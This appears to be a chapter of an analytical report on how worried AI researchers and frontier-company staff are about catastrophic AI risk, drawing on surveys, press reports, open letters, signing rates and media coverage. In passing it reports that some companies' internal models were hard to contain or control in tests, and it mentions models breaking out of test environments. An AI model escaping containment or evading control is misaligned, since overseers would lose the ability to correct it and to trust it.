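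Wording can also change the estimates. In AI Impacts' results, the median probability given was 10% for a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI and 5% for one that AI caused in any way. The first is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and mentioning loss of control may have brought a vivid scenario to mind.

An experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues describe, produced a far larger effect. College graduates gave estimates of the danger from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. She argues that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, whereas many respondents chose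 10% or more. Her argument makes it unlikely that the typical respondent meant a tiny risk, but the exact figure of 5% is not very reliable.

It is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts' phrase covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and Grace accepts that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the probability respondents gave. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore simplified what researchers had said.

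None of this weakens the comparison between sectors much. Academics and industry scientists answered the same questions, with versions assigned at random, so a misleading phrase should have shifted both groups' answers in the same direction. The surveys are better evidence that the two groups hold similar views than of how large the danger is, or even of how large researchers think it is.

### How few frontier scientists take part

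As in the employment figures, "industry" in these surveys includes many companies that don't build frontier models. Even if academia and industry have the same median level of worry, scientists at frontier companies could be much more or much less worried than that.

Surveys usually find people through their publications, which makes staff at frontier AI companies hard to reach. Many engineers at these companies never publish, and stricter review at companies such as Google DeepMind may have reduced the number of papers from those who used to. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The team warned that researchers' opinions could become harder to learn as more of the field moves into secretive companies.

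Even a study of experts on AI risk may include very few scientists from frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and 9 at frontier AI companies. If three people in a random sample of nine agreed with a statement, the share among all frontier staff could be from about 7% to 70%. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed only seven frontier scientists, so their study has the same weakness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences of its own, recommended that future studies focus on researchers who develop frontier systems.

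A frontier company could reach most of its staff with a survey, but employees might doubt that their answers were anonymous, and the company would decide whether to publish the results. An outside organisation that the staff trusted would do better, particularly if it asked respondents both how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they would state that view publicly under their own name. Together, the answers would give a direct estimate of how willing worried and unworried employees are to speak.

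### What employees tell reporters

Until someone does this on a large scale, much of the evidence about private opinion inside frontier companies comes from journalists' unnamed sources. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their company's strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

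Unnamed employees can describe things that surveys don't cover, such as the behaviour of a model that outsiders have never seen. They can also criticise their employer's plans in terms that would be risky to use under their own names. Their accounts are up to date, whereas the survey O'Donovan's team published in March 2026 recorded what researchers thought in the summer of 2024.

Anonymous sources cannot establish how common their view is, even when it is attributed to "many" employees. Thirty frightened employees could give a reporter more than enough material whether 60 or 6,000 of their colleagues agreed with them. An employee who thinks the models are fine has little reason to risk a job by telling a journalist so, while one who has just lost an internal argument about a release may hope that publicity will reopen it. Readers can't check a source's motives or how close the source is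 to the work.

The companies' responses give the Axios report some support. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Both replies are consistent with real concern about the models, though they don't show how many employees share it. The employees' fear is about particular models and whether to release them, so it is not directly comparable with a survey answer about the long-run chance of extinction.

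Jacob Coxon gave a similar account under his own name when he left Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, even the company scientists who speak publicly are toning down their views, so the public will underestimate how worried they are.

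But private remarks do not always reflect what people believe either. Staff may exaggerate in conversation, or joke about the end of the world because their colleagues do. At a company whose leaders warn of extinction, an employee who thinks the danger is small may find it harder to say so to colleagues than in an anonymous survey.

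## Open letters signed by company employees

Open letters show how many company employees will put their names to a statement about AI risk, which anonymous surveys cannot do. In June 2024, employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that criticised their employers, with 13 signatories. A July 2026 letter that some employers endorsed had more than 1,300, and a smaller share of them signed anonymously.

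### "A Right to Warn"

Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, because the companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems and have little duty to share it. The 13 signatories were current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company responsible, and some said they feared retaliation. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

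1. to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish critics by withholding money they have already earned;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

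The fourth request goes well beyond what companies have accepted. OpenAI's January 2026 policy still treats leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct.

Of the letter's five signatories who were current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Six of the eight former employees gave their names. This is what one would expect if employment discourages people from speaking, but with only 13 people, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in twelve even if leaving made no difference. The letter's three outside endorsers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all had secure academic positions or had retired.

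The signatories revealed little about what they had seen. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. Outsiders could not tell whether confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from saying more or whether they had no scandal to report.

At least three of the signatories were working at frontier companies two years after speaking out. Nanda was still at Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI, had joined Anthropic. All three signed the much larger letter of July 2026. Saunders and Ziegler's experience may not be typical, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which they had criticised.

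### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, addressed the US government instead of the signatories' employers. It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It added that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It therefore asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

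The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, propose a particular rule or mention extinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories, and that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

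A signature is weak evidence of how worried an employee is, because people with very different views signed the same letter. On the first day, 70 signatories added comments, which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces on the code-sharing site GitHub along with the list of names. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that attempts to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

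The letter was also unusually safe to sign, at least for employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed it. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also signed, and with their company, which in early June had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

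Meta's staff received a more mixed message. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter. On the same day, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*.

Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios. A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed that help to OpenAI's researchers. The difference matters because researchers might have drafted the text on their own initiative, whereas a press office would have wanted to protect the company. Korbak and colleagues credit Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, with coining the term "pacing", so at least one important word seems to have come from a researcher.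 But if managers also had a say before most people saw the petition, the signatures would show how many employees supported a text their employer found acceptable, and some of them may have wanted to say much more.

### Who signed anonymously

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them (24%) anonymously. The list gives each anonymous signatory's employer, so readers can compare companies.

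| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

The gap between the anonymous shares at Google and OpenAI is too wide to be due to chance. Google's staff may have had more reason to fear their employer, which did not join OpenAI and Anthropic in endorsing the letter. If so, Meta's share should also have been high, because its chief executive was publicly mocking talk of doom, but it was as low as OpenAI's. Meta had only 62 signatories, however, so its figure is much less certain.

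Fear of their employer cannot be the only reason signatories stay anonymous. Almost a quarter of the signatories at Anthropic withheld their names from a letter that their chief executive had signed. Some may have wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse, or to keep their opinions from a future employer, and others may simply be private.

Anonymous signatories were also less likely to comment. Only 5 of the 267 did so (2%), compared with 65 of the 867 named ones (7%). Some serving staff strongly criticised their industry, and even their employer, under their own names, although they could have commented anonymously. Swante Scholz, a Google employee, wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them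 "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Anonymity was about twice as common in a letter that put pressure on the signatories' employers. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using its AI models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon turned to Google and OpenAI, whose employees responded with "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their leaders to refuse as well. When Engadget reported on it, the letter had over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous.

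The organisers verified that each signatory worked for Google or OpenAI, then let them choose whether to be named. Readers could therefore trust the number of signatures without employers learning who had signed anonymously. Employees who withheld their names still had to trust the organisers to keep them secret, which may have been easier because the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. "A Right to Warn" had asked companies for a similar combination of proof and secrecy in their internal reporting channels.

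The February signatories also explained why numbers mattered. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). This resembles Timur Kuran's account of how people who hide their opposition lead others to hide theirs. Anonymous signatures can help break this pattern because colleagues who don't want to object alone need to know how many others agree, but not who they are.

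| Letter | Whom it asked to act | Signatories | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | AI companies | 13 | 46% (80% of serving staff) |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Over 450 at one count | About 50% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", first day, July 2026 | The US government | 1,134 | 24% |

One would expect this pattern if employees hide their names when a letter might annoy their employer. However, the letters differ in subject, and the February signatories had reason to fear the government as well as their managers. The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its refusal, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk".

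### How large a share of each company signed

On the evening the July letter came out, the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated each company's signing rate by dividing its number of signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduced the figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signing rate | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
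| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The estimates are rough. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date, and some employees don't have one. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if their job title also includes it. These errors are probably small compared with a fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google.

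The Google figure has a more serious problem, because its denominator appears to cover only Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, while its numerator includes anyone who gave Google as their employer. One signatory, for example, was a security officer for media and entertainment clients at Google Cloud. If only half of the 199 worked at DeepMind, the laboratory's rate was about 1%. Dividing instead by Google's whole workforce, which Lee (2026) put at about 187,000, gives a rate of 0.1% but counts many people who have nothing to do with AI.

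Both corrections lower Google's rate and strengthen the conclusion that it was well below Anthropic's. The rates would be equal only if all 199 worked at DeepMind and DeepMind had only about 2,000 employees, a fifth of the LinkedIn figure. Leaving out anonymous signatures also widens the gap. On the first-day list, named signatories made up 7.3% of Anthropic's staff and 1.2% of the Google figure, a ratio of six to one.

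These rates describe employees in general, but the debate about expert opinion concerns researchers. The signatories included recruiters, lawyers and sales staff. Mowshowitz also noticed that the organisers seemed to have focused on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed, so the letter can't show whether junior researchers were less worried, more cautious or harder to reach.

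### Why Anthropic's staff signed more often

A signing rate depends on both the share of employees who agree with a letter and the share of those who agree who sign it. Trask's figures for the July letter don't separate the two, and fit either of the following cases equally well. If half the staff at each company agreed with the letter, then about 20% of those who agreed signed at Anthropic, 7% at OpenAI and 4% at Google. If 20% of those who agreed signed at every company, then about 49% of Anthropic's staff agreed, 17% of OpenAI's and 10% of Google's.

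Differences in what employers tolerate would explain why Google had both the lowest signing rate and the highest share of anonymous signatures. They explain less well why Anthropic's signing rate was three times OpenAI's, since both companies endorsed the letter. If fear had kept OpenAI's staff from signing, more of those who did sign would probably have done so anonymously, but OpenAI's signers hid their names less often than Anthropic's. The most frightened employees may still have distrusted even an anonymous form and not signed at all.

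Anthropic's staff may also be more worried about risk, as Jacob Coxon, a signatory who had worked at both companies, suggested. The company's reputation for caution attracts worried applicants, and it may prefer to hire them. Its employees would then be more likely to sign even if employees of every company felt equally free to speak.

About 90% of Anthropic's staff did not sign, so any pressure to sign was weak. Some employees may also have signed because they did not want to be missing from a list that included the chief executive and several founders.

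The way organisers collect signatures could produce the whole difference. People usually sign a letter because a colleague sends it to them. Suppose half of Anthropic's staff and a tenth of Google's heard about the letter in time, and a fifth of those people signed. The rates would be 10% and 2%, almost exactly Trask's estimates, even if employees at both companies had the same beliefs and fears. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the campaign, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. If they and the first signatories knew more people at Anthropic, that alone would make its rate higher.

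The timing suggests that collecting signatures in advance mattered a lot. According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out and 1,324 by 2 August, an increase of 17%. In September, Fortune (2026) still gave the total as more than 1,300. Fairly few employees at these companies signed after publication, even though they could all see that hundreds of colleagues and several executives had. Either most people willing to sign had already done so in private, or seeing others sign persuaded fewer people than Kuran's model would suggest.

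The February letter grew much faster in public. Lee counted 223 signatures, 176 from Google and 47 from OpenAI, and the total eventually reached nearly a thousand. Part of that growth was probably a reaction to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

A general reluctance to sign letters is also unlikely to explain Google's low rate in July. Almost 400 of the first 450 people to sign the February letter were Google employees, about twice as many as signed the July letter on its first day, even though the February letter put pressure on their own management. Google is far larger than OpenAI, so it should supply more signatures to a letter that interests staff outside the AI laboratories. Many of its employees may care about surveillance and weapons but have no opinion about automated AI research, or may never have heard of the July letter.

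The July letter is also limited as evidence of the balance of opinion, because employees who thought such preparations unnecessary had nothing to sign. The list shows that many people at frontier companies will publicly support a cautious request, but not how readily their unworried colleagues speak publicly.

### Strong wording or many signatures

A blunter version of the July letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had earlier urged company researchers to speak more plainly in interviews, went through the letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed and praised its clear warning about automated AI research, but thought that overall it was "softpedaling".

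Soares objected first to the opening, where the signatories say that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". By his account, experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would announce that better commutes were not guaranteed.

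His most interesting complaint was about the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of current problems, such as models breaking out of their test environments, while many signatories meant AI systems that could escape control and replace humanity. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would do much against a self-improving superintelligence. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

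Mowshowitz agreed with that sentence and wished the signatories could have used it, but believed many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop". He thought the drafters were deliberately ambiguous and were right to be. They asked for preparation instead of immediate action, chose "pacing" over "pause" or "shutdown", and avoided spelling out the threat to human survival, so people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act. He thought the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing important supporters.

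The wording of an open letter affects how concerned a company's employees appear to be. Suppose that 400 of a company's 1,000 employees would sign a request to prepare for a slowdown. Of those 400, 100 would also sign a demand to slow down now, and 20 would also sign a demand to stop. The mildest letter would get 400 signatures, which may impress a senator, but it would not show that 20 of the signers were more alarmed than the rest. The strongest letter would identify those 20 but make the other 98% of employees look unconcerned. A letter that let each person tick the strongest statement they accepted would avoid both problems, though managers might find it easier to endorse a single mild sentence.

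The July letter greatly understated how worried some of its signatories were. Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks were all on the first-day list, and six weeks later all three were publicly warning of human extinction. They could have changed their minds over the summer, but Hubinger and Marks described a belief that AI developers already held.

By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement named extinction but proposed no policy. Company executives signed both, so the word "extinction" alone does not stop them from signing. It may be harder to get signatures for a statement that both explicitly warns of extinction and asks for constraints on the signatories' own companies.

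A mild letter might also make stronger statements easier later. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that by mid-September Amodei had published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and that other major developers backed him. His call went further than the request he had signed in July. The letter may have helped by showing executives how many of their staff would support them, but by then OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation had also changed the debate.

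## Incentives and news coverage that favour alarm

Public debate may leave out some worried employees and still make AI researchers as a whole look more worried than they are. Companies may profit from describing their products as dangerously powerful, or from rules that burden their rivals. Philanthropists pay people who think the risk is large, and news of an alarming resignation spreads further than calm disagreement. Employees who doubt the danger may also keep quiet at companies whose leaders take it seriously. Each of these explanations could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

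### Ng's and Dietterich's objections

A week after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Andrew Ng responded in a public letter, *Existential Risk?* (2023). He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that AI could produce biased or inaccurate results, displace workers and concentrate power, but thought its benefits to health care, education and living standards were far greater. He said he respected Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the statement, and planned to talk to people who might explain how AI could cause extinction.

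Ng's main objection is that the danger is not real. If he is right, the worried researchers are mistaken, but the public could still know how many of them there are. Ng also passed on a claim about that number from Chris Manning, a Stanford professor who works on language processing. Manning had argued that the field has a "large, quiet majority" that builds useful software and does not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd".

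Whether that majority exists depends on how high a chance of disaster its members can assign. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad long-run outcomes at least a 5% chance, so most did not dismiss the danger. But 62% gave such outcomes less than a 10% chance. Manning also said that the quiet majority believes people can mitigate the risks, and a researcher could agree while putting the chance of disaster at 5%.

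In 2023 the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich told the technology news site VentureBeat that the organisations warning of extinction from AI get their funding by convincing donors that the danger is real. He did not question their sincerity, but thought financial incentives were always worth examining. He included his own, since researchers like him are funded by agencies and companies that expect AI to be useful. His argument is a reason to discount both alarm and reassurance, but he did not establish which of them money encourages more.

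### What companies could gain from warnings

A machine that could wipe out humanity would have to be extremely capable, so a company that warns of extinction is also advertising its technology. The warning may attract investors, customers and ambitious recruits, and it could also distract regulators. Ng cited an article in The Atlantic that called AI doomerism "a decoy", and argued that trying to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons takes time away from privacy, transparency or antitrust rules, which technology companies would find less convenient.

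Others suspect that companies want regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors. In its headline for *Anthropic Armageddon*, the Washington Examiner wrote that Dario Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Anthropic's revenue was more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). At that rate, a safety rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would take less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue and 40% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million a year. But lawmakers can exempt small companies, and New York's RAISE Act puts its duties on large frontier developers. One way to test a company's motives is to check whether it supports such exemptions.

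A coordinated slowdown could also save the companies money. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending, rather than safety. A company that cuts spending alone may fall behind, but if all of them slow down together, each can keep its place. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies of coordinating to slow the technology's development, according to a headline listed in Li (2026), *共和党斥AI危险论*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The savings would go to the companies and their shareholders, so this motive could explain an executive's call for a slowdown much better than Hinton's.

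### Moreno's charge against Amodei

Amodei's critics disagree about what his warnings do for Anthropic. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's story is second-hand, but it fits the suspicion that Anthropic uses talk of danger to gain power. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) described the long post in which Amodei defended the company's approach to regulation and to talking about risk.

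Other critics complained that Amodei's talk of job losses and concentrated power had turned the public against AI, which would presumably be bad for business. According to Semafor, he admitted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, and argued that the best answer to criticism was "actually curing cancer". He also endorsed a central regulator similar to FINRA, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and gets most of its funding from their fees. Such a regulator might suit an established company better than a government agency would.

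On 5 October, ahead of Anthropic's expected stock market listing, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Dario Amodei to complain about his "alarmist approach". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) quoted much of the letter. Moreno wrote that he could not understand how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that the product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He cited Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and Amodei's own 25% chance that the technology would go "really, really badly". He wanted Amodei to say more about how AI could defend the country and, according to Li, added that dealing with the risks did not require pausing development.

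Moreno accused Amodei of contradicting himself and spreading panic, but did not accuse him of frightening people to sell shares. If the warnings put investors off, they are poor marketing and cost Anthropic money. If they attract investors, Anthropic has a commercial reason to repeat them, and Moreno was wrong to expect the danger to deter buyers. Nobody knows how investors would have valued the company if Amodei had said nothing. American law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, so a chief executive who believed in the danger could not simply have kept it from them.

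### How far the reply holds

Defenders of the warnings reply that the worry is older than the commercial interest. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and when he had no AI product to sell, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This is good evidence that commercial interest did not create the worry, but it doesn't show why executives repeat it now, or whether they would repeat it as often if it hurt their business.

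Altman's later statements fit the marketing theory poorly. In September 2024, when OpenAI was seeking billions of dollars from investors, he published an essay called *The Intelligence Age* that did not mention extinction. Perhaps talk of extinction helps a small company that needs attention but hurts it once it has customers. Other technology companies have rarely used such talk, which suggests that alarm is not an easy way to sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018.

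Defenders also point out that researchers with nothing to sell share the worry. Hinton is the clearest example because he is retired and has no company to promote. Bengio now runs an institute whose funding depends on people taking the danger seriously, but he was already warning of it in 2023, before he founded the institute. Both cases show that researchers can be worried without being paid for it, but anonymous surveys are better evidence of how many are. AI Impacts found academics about as worried as industry scientists, although critics have questioned the survey's funding.

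The weakest part of the reply is that companies have lobbied against regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Li described a more recent dispute over a plan that a White House office drafted in May 2026. The plan would have required the government to evaluate each frontier model for 60 days, followed by a 75-day trial with a limited group of users, and would have let the government block models it considered too risky. Citing press reports, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote that the plan became voluntary and narrower after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk then reportedly complained to President Trump, after which the testing period fell from 90 days to 30.

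This lobbying does little to show whether the companies' warnings are sincere. It counts against the idea that they spread alarm because they want any regulation they can get, but a company can support rules that hurt its rivals and oppose those that hurt itself. The original plan could have delayed every new frontier model by 135 days, and the leading companies had the most to lose from that. A company could also sincerely fear extinction and think this plan was a bad one.

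### Paying people to worry

Safety philanthropy can make the field look more worried even if no one exaggerates. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers is evenly split between worried and calm, and 2% of each side speak publicly, which gives 10 worried speakers and 10 calm ones. A foundation pays another 10 worried researchers, who would otherwise have stayed silent, to study the danger and talk about it. The public now hears from 20 worried researchers and 10 calm ones, so the field looks 67% worried. If each of the 10 funded researchers gives five interviews and everyone else who speaks publicly gives one, 86% of the interviews will be with worried researchers.

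Calm researchers have fewer jobs of this kind. A scientist who thinks the danger is negligible would usually rather work on medical imaging or better chips than spend a career explaining why something won't happen. Manning's majority may be quiet simply because its members are busy with other work. Companies do pay lobbyists and press officers to reassure the public, but they are not usually researchers, so they do not add to the number of calm experts.

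The size of this effect is unknown. Much safety funding pays for technical work that never reaches a general audience, and many recipients were worried before they received funding. A useful study would compare the public statements of researchers who narrowly won a safety grant with those of researchers who narrowly missed one, both before and after the decision. If the winners gave higher estimates of the danger afterwards, the funding would be changing what people say. If their estimates stayed the same but they gave more interviews, it would only be making existing worry more visible.

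### Alarm in the news

Coxon's resignation reached a huge audience. An engineer who announced that he still works at Anthropic and expects things to turn out fine would be unlikely to get the same response. A few posts like Coxon's can dominate what people remember about a debate.

Extinction, however, comes up much less in ordinary news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined how news media in 27 countries covered the harms of AI. Existential threats featured in only 9.0% of the European coverage, and Europe was one of the two regions that emphasised them most. In O'Donovan's survey, between 3% and 12% of researchers gave existential risk or something close to it as their main worry. A share of news coverage is not equivalent to a share of researchers, but these figures give no sign that newspapers focus on extinction far more than researchers do.

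Coverage of AI has become more negative, though mostly for other reasons. CARMA, a firm that monitors media for business clients, classed 57% of coverage in 2025 as positive in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Its later report, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), put the figure at 47% for the first half of 2026 and found that negative coverage had risen from 13% to 28%. Loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons then overtook it. The data end in June, before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so the second half of the year may look very different.

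### Whom journalists quote

Most studies of AI news find that business speakers get more space than academics, though the size of the gap varies widely. Sanchis covered 500 outlets worldwide. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) covered only the New York Times. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues) identified 1,247 speakers in ten German newspapers. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) sampled newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States.

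| Study | Articles | Dates | Business | Academics or scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchis | 6,006 | January–June 2026 | 55% | 14% |
| Barakat | Not stated | January–March 2024 | 67% | Part of the other 33% |
| Lüders and colleagues | 905 | November 2022–April 2024 | 30% | 30% |
| Zai and colleagues, excluding journalists | 1,588 | November 2020–November 2022 | 36% | 31% |

The 55% in Sanchis's report consists of chief executives (30%) and other senior executives (25%), many of them from companies that use AI but don't build it. She writes in her summary that chief executives alone make up almost half, which does not match her chart. Barakat's figure covers only the commercial technology industry. Barakat also found that the New York Times tended to present experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they argued.

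Companies' dominance of the news does not show whether coverage is mostly alarming or reassuring, because chief executives disagree about risk. Amodei warns of catastrophe, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia has dismissed such fears. If a newspaper replaces a quotation from Huang with one from Amodei, the company share stays the same but readers see more alarm. Amodei's share of the coverage of AI leaders rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026, while Huang's fell from 13% to 10%. Sanchis attributes Amodei's rise mainly to Anthropic's clashes with the US government, so the extra coverage was not necessarily about extinction.

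To learn the direction, researchers have to record both what each speaker says and whom they work for. Zai and colleagues did this by hand. Some of the statements they coded either said that AI would transform the world for the better or warned that it might escape control or destroy humanity. The table gives the share of these that were warnings.

| Speaker | Statements of either kind | Apocalyptic |
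|---|---|---|
| Business | 165 | 13% |
| Scientists | 118 | 18% |
| Journalists | 641 | 27% |
| Civil society | 115 | 44% |

When scientists in the news made sweeping claims about AI, they were overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and the small gap between them and business speakers could be due to chance. Journalists made 63% of the apocalyptic statements, but such statements were only about 4% of everything the team coded. The sample ends about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Hinton and Bengio had not yet begun their public warnings.

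The tone of an article depended heavily on whether the people quoted had a stake in the technology. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles from three American newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022. When everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% of articles were mainly positive, compared with 12% when nobody quoted did. Of the 32 articles that cited former company employees, 56% were mainly critical, compared with 30% of those citing current company or business sources. Part of that gap may be because journalists are more likely to call former employees who have a complaint. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to human existence.

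No count from 2024 or later breaks down views on extinction by the speaker's employer. Sanchis found that coverage featuring chief executives was more positive than coverage featuring any other group, but positive coverage of AI is mostly about productivity and growth. An executive who praises AI's effect on office work may still think AI could cause human extinction.

### Looking for silent sceptics

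Employees of safety-minded companies who doubt the danger would be hard to find even if there were many. A worried employee can resign, leak a document, complain to a regulator or sign a letter, each of which leaves a record. An employee who thinks the danger is tiny has nothing to resign over and keeps working. Outsiders also cannot tell which of the Anthropic employees who did not sign the July letter are sceptics.

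The organisers of the next letter could publish how many people they approached, how many refused and the reasons they gave. They could also let employees register disagreement, openly or anonymously. Researchers could interview everyone who leaves a safety-minded company in a given year, including those who say nothing publicly. Someone who has moved to a job outside AI has less reason to please former colleagues, and might admit that they never believed the warnings.

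An anonymous survey could ask employees how likely they think a catastrophe is, and also what they think their colleagues would say. If 40% of staff put the chance below 1% but the average employee guessed that only 10% of colleagues did, many sceptics would evidently be keeping their views to themselves.

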